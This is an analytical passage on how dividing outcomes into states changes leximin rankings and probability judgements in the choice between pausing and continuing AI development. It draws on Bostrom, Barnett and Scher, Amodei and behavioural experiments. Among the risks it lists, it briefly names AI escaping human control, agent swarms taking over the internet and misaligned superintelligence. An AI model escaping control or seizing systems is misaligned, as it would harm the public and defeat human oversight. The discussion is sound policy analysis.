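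Nautilus reports that the American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation. In the base table's terms, Holliday and Fithian propose Pause, while Amodei proposes a slower and more careful Build.

### How a pause could fail

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Some concern politics, such as a backlash from supporters of AI or a loss of trust in people whose warnings did not come true. Six others describe a pause that lets a disaster happen or causes one:

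- **A rival state carries on.** Work on AI could move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative countries. This is also Amodei's first reason for rejecting a pause. Anthropic, in a discussion of two scenarios for the US and China in 2028, calls the result it fears an "authoritarian triumph".
- **An undeclared project succeeds.** Countries that sign an agreement could cheat by running covert programmes. Bostrom does not spell out what such a project would do to the world if it succeeded.
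- **Development restarts faster.** Hardware and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that progress after it is explosive and riskier than steady progress would have been. In the extreme case, superintelligence could run on consumer hardware, where nobody could govern it.
- **Enforcement leads to conflict.** Countries could accuse each other of cheating.
- **A catastrophe strikes that AI would have prevented.** A pause would prolong humanity's exposure to dangers that more advanced AI could have reduced.
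- **The controls outlast their purpose.** Enforcement could push the world towards totalitarianism, or a temporary pause could harden into a permanent ban.

Holliday and Fithian's proposal would reduce the danger of a faster restart, because factories would stop adding to the stock of chips that can train new models. It would not by itself stop anyone from improving algorithms.

Bostrom comes close to claiming that a pause could lead to extinction only in the case of the missed catastrophe. He writes in his introduction that humanity already faces some existential risk, which seems set to increase as powerful technologies other than AI emerge. But "existential risk" usually also covers a permanent collapse that some people survive, so he does not quite say that a pause could end with everyone dead.

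Giving Pause a 0 in the base table therefore requires an argument that none of these writers makes in full. In S2, a rival's AI kills everyone, but an AI built now would not have. Amodei thinks the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build the AI, which is a reason to expect such a difference. But his stated worry about authoritarian states is that they would build powerful AI first. People who think a rival's AI would kill everyone usually think an AI built now would too, so they consider S2 impossible.

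### How building could be fatal

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt AI development. Their paper *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists four large risks of continuing that development. AI could escape human control, which they consider the default outcome of building superintelligence soon and which would probably end in extinction. People could misuse AI, for example to make biological weapons. Great powers could go to war over it. The world could also become stuck with harmful values or a stable global dictatorship.

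They explicitly connect extinction only with loss of control, and describe misuse and war as causing "catastrophic harm". Their summary is less careful, since it introduces all four as sources of catastrophe, "including human extinction". Bostrom reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a stronger claim, that the arrival of superintelligence would almost certainly mean doom. Bostrom himself thinks that even if someone deployed a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with ours, it is far from certain that everyone would die. Amodei's most specific forecast in his September essay is milder still. He worries that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, with worse to follow if AI becomes more powerful without better safeguards.

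| Option | What goes wrong | Described by | Result they describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Rival state carries on | Bostrom, Amodei, Anthropic | Authoritarian states lead in AI |
| Pause | Undeclared project succeeds | Bostrom | Not stated |
| Pause | Faster restart | Bostrom | A riskier arrival of advanced AI |
| Pause | Conflict over enforcement | Bostrom | Geopolitical conflict |
| Pause | Catastrophe AI would have prevented | Bostrom | Existential risk |
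| Pause | Controls outlast their purpose | Bostrom | Totalitarianism or a permanent ban |
| Build | Loss of control | Barnett and Scher | Probably extinction |
| Build | Misuse | Barnett and Scher | Catastrophic harm |
| Build | War over AI | Barnett and Scher | Catastrophic harm |
| Build | Harmful lock-in | Barnett and Scher | A lasting global dictatorship |

The two sides also disagree about how likely some of these failures are, though leximin does not use likelihoods. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as low under an internationally coordinated halt and high if the US government races to build advanced AI. They rate the risk of harmful lock-in under a halt as medium, the same as under today's light regulation, so they partly share Bostrom's worry about controls.

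### Three tables from one list

Suppose for now that every listed failure that could conceivably kill everyone does. That gives five fatal failures for Pause and three for Build, leaving out the dictatorships and the permanent ban, which humanity would survive. Extinction scores 0 whatever causes it. As in the base table, an AI that does not kill everyone causes severe harm (1), and a pause that holds leads to little harm (2).

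An analyst who is mainly worried about AI might list each building failure separately and put all the pause failures in one column:

| | Loss of control | Misuse | War over AI | Pause fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pause | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

From worst to best, Build is (0, 0, 0, 1) and Pause is (0, 2, 2, 2). Pause ranks higher at the second entry.

A colleague who has spent her career on arms control might do the reverse:

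| | Building fails | Rival state | Undeclared project | Faster restart | Conflict | Missed catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pause | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Build is now (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and Pause is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2). They again first differ at the second entry, where Build's is higher, so Build ranks higher. Both analysts may merge failures as they do because the merged failures are duplicates when Build and Pause are the only options.

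Using the list exactly as it stands, with three building failures and five pause failures, would favour Build at the fourth entry. But the pause failures seem to come in finer pieces. In three of them (the rival state, the undeclared project and the faster restart), what kills everyone is an AI that nobody controls, and this is a single item on the building side. Putting these three together gives both sides what looks like the same grain:

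| | Build: loss of control | Build: misuse | Build: war | Pause: loss of control | Pause: conflict | Pause: missed catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pause | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lists are (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2), and Pause ranks higher at the fourth entry.

This ranking assumes that surviving a pause is better than surviving an AI built now, which many people would dispute. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, and estimates that medicine developed by superintelligence could raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,400. On those figures, building now would lengthen the average life of people alive today as long as the chance of extinction is below 97%. Leximin cannot use that calculation, only the ranking of outcomes behind it. A government that agreed with Bostrom would put survival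 with AI above survival without it, and Build would then rank higher in the third table. The rankings in the first two tables would stay the same, because the options there differ in how many 0s they have.

### What "a like grain" could mean

The third table groups failures by what causes the deaths. An analyst could instead group them by who builds the fatal AI. During or after a pause, it could be a rival state, an undeclared project or the original companies once they restart. Without a pause, it could be a private company, a government project or a rival in the race. If the analyst counts these separately, along with the other fatal failures, each option has five fatal states. The first five entries then tie, and Pause ranks higher at the sixth.

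If the government takes over the private companies and runs a single national project, a scenario that Barnett and Scher consider, Build has one fewer fatal state and ranks higher at the fifth entry. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control as high whether companies or the government build the AI, so only the number of builders has changed.

Failures can also be grouped by cause. Distrust between governments could explain the rival state, the undeclared project and the conflict over enforcement, which leaves Pause with three causes of extinction: distrust, a faster restart and a missed catastrophe. Competition could explain both a loss of control and a war under Build, because rivals who are racing cut corners and threaten each other. Build then has only two causes, competition and misuse, so it ranks higher at the third entry. But competition might also explain why governments distrust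 each other. If so, one cause lies behind most of the list, but it can't be a single column, because Build is fatal in some of those cases and Pause in others.

The failures can also happen together. For example, one country might cheat on an agreement while another accuses it and starts a war. States must be mutually exclusive, and the split of S2 in the base table met this requirement by assuming that only one rival would get there first. Without such an assumption, an analyst can list every combination of the eight fatal failures, which makes 256 states. Build is survivable in the 32 states that contain no building failure, and Pause in the eight that contain no pause failure. Build is therefore fatal in 224 states and Pause in 248, so Build does better at the 225th entry and ranks higher. If the analyst starts from the six failures in the third table instead, there are 64 states and each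 option is fatal in 56 of them. Pause then does better at the 57th entry and ranks higher. Listing combinations makes the states mutually exclusive, but the option with more failures on the original list still has more fatal states.

So far we have assumed that every failure kills everyone, which is more than most of the writers claim. If we follow their claims instead, only loss of control leads to extinction, and every other failure leads to severe harm. Build's worst level is then 0 and Pause's is 1, so leximin ranks Pause higher at the first entry, however anyone divides the states.

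One more fatal state is enough to reverse the ranking. If the catastrophe that AI would have prevented counts as extinction, each option has one 0. With all ten failures in the list as separate states, Pause still ranks higher, but the options don't differ until the seventh entry, because Build leads to severe harm in nine states and Pause in five. If an analyst then divides the missed catastrophe into an engineered pandemic and a nuclear war, Pause has two 0s. The second entry now decides the ranking in Build's favor, so the other eight failures no longer affect it.

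The writers' claims about severity may also fail to settle the leximin ranking, because they describe what each failure would probably lead to, while leximin starts from the worst that could happen. A rival state's AI might dominate the world or kill everyone, and a careful analyst would give each possibility its own state. Nearly every failure on the list has some fatal version, however unlikely, so she would be back to comparing long lists of 0s unless she were willing to rule out the unlikely versions.

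Dividing outcomes equally finely can therefore mean using equal numbers, similar causes of death, similar builders or similar root causes, and these give different rankings. Requiring equal numbers is the least informative, because it guarantees a tie on extinction whatever is on the list. The ranking then depends on which kind of survival is better.

### How splitting changes people's judgements

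Like leximin, people's probability judgments are sensitive to how the possibilities are divided up. Decision analysts often obtain probabilities by giving someone a list of events, exactly one of which will happen, and asking how likely each one is. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, showed that the answers lean systematically towards equal probabilities for all the listed events. The probability someone gives an event therefore depends on how the analyst divided up the possibilities, which is called partition dependence. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by giving every event an equal share and then adjust too little for what they believe.

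Even the wording of a question can suggest a way to divide up the possibilities. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of a 2003 experiment by Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich, illustrates this with the weather. Someone who wonders whether or not Sunday will be hotter than every other day that week may think of two cases and start from a probability of 1/2. Someone who wonders which day will be the hottest may think of seven cases and start from 1/7 for the same event.

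*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models this kind of judgement as a mixture of the support a person sees for an event and a prior belief that all the events are equally likely. In an invented example, an official choosing between Build and Pause has evidence that supports S1, where only building is fatal, at 70% and S2, where only a pause is fatal, at 30%. She gives 60% weight to the evidence and 40% to the prior that both states are equally likely.

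| Her list of states | Probability of S1 | Probability of S2 |
|---|---|---|
| S1, S2 | 62% | 38% |
| S1, S2 in five parts | 49% | 51% |
| S1 in three parts, S2 | 72% | 28% |
| Equal shares alone, S1 and S2 in five parts | 17% | 83% |

Dividing S2 into five parts changes which option the official considers more dangerous, although her evidence has not changed. The last row, where she ignores her evidence completely, matches the first step of leximin when the worst levels tie. In this model, she moves part of the way towards leximin's ranking.

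Merging states does not remove the bias. With only two states, she estimates S2 at 38% instead of the correct 30%, because equal shares pull her estimate towards 50%. The mixture gives 30% if she divides S1 into seven equally supported parts and S2 into three, but she would have to know the correct figure already to choose that division.

*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found in two studies that when ordinary people give a range instead of a single probability, the range also depends on how the possibilities are divided. By contrast, splitting does not affect the set of distributions that Gajdos and Kandil use to represent ignorance.

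### Splitting when the odds are known

Splitting can also matter when people know the probabilities. Suppose a ticket numbered from 1 to 100 wins £10 if its number is between 1 and 30. An experimenter can show this in a table with one column for tickets 1 to 30, or in a table with two columns, for 1 to 15 and 16 to 30. The chance of winning is 30% either way. An event-splitting effect occurs if people give the prize a different weight in the two tables.

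According to regret theory, people care about which outcomes the options give in the same state, since they may regret an option more when the alternative would have paid better in that state. Earlier experiments had found such "juxtaposition effects" but had not controlled for the number of states in which each outcome occurred. Starmer and Sugden (1993), in *Testing for juxtaposition and event splitting effects*, tested for juxtaposition and event-splitting separately. Their results suggest that what looked like juxtaposition was largely event-splitting. Humphrey (1995), in *Regret Aversion or Event-Splitting Effects?*, tested the two explanations against each other again, with both complete and incomplete information, and his results supported theirs.

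Event-splitting may also explain some famous violations of decision theory. In the Allais paradox, people's choices between two gambles change when an experimenter replaces a prize that both gambles offer with the same probability, although expected utility theory implies that their choices should stay the same. For example, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Splitting the 11% chance into chances of 10% and 1% makes it easier to see that the two choices have the same structure. In the second of two experiments, *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* found that splitting outcomes eliminated the paradox. Humphrey discusses how event-splitting could also explain experiments in which people's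 preferences seemed to run in a circle.

These last findings suggest that splitting can also improve people's judgement. People's choices came closer to expected utility when the Allais gambles were shown in finer pieces, so the coarser description was more misleading. A longer list can make options easier to compare, and it can remind people of dangers they had overlooked.

### Lists by experts and advocates

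Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause could backfire, and Barnett and Scher list four large risks from continuing. Someone who gave all 18 items equal probability would assign 78% to a pause backfiring before considering any of them. The lists don't justify that figure. Bostrom's items overlap, he gives no probabilities for them, and he says that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. Each of Barnett and Scher's four risks covers a whole family of disasters. The lists differ in length because Bostrom was describing the side effects of one policy, while Barnett and Scher were sorting the reasons for a research agenda.

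An advocate can exploit this without lying by writing a list that is detailed on one side and brief on the other. Fox and Clemen note that analysts have considerable discretion over how they ask for probabilities, so an honest analyst can produce the same effect by accident, like the expert on treaty evasion whose list strengthened the case for Build. If an official who receives such a list uses leximin, the extra columns affect the ranking directly, and they may also affect her sense of which dangers are serious enough to include.

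The experiments do not show how large this effect would be in a government's choice about AI. They used ordinary judgements and choices in which people had some idea of the probabilities or learned them from the experimenter, and none involved extinction. They also do not help to justify leximin, because people's tendency to give more weight to an outcome when it appears in more columns is no reason to think that the number of columns should matter.

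*Testing Independence Conditions in the Presence of Errors and Splitting Effects* (Birnbaum, Schmidt and Schneider, 2010) presented every choice in both merged and split form, and repeated the choices to separate real effects from random inconsistency in people's answers. A government could check its officials in a similar way by giving them the first two tables above, some time apart, and asking each time which option is more likely to end in extinction. If their answers differ, they should discuss the evidence for each failure until the difference goes away. Leximin also gives opposite answers to the two tables, but discussing the evidence will not change this, because the rule takes no account of it.
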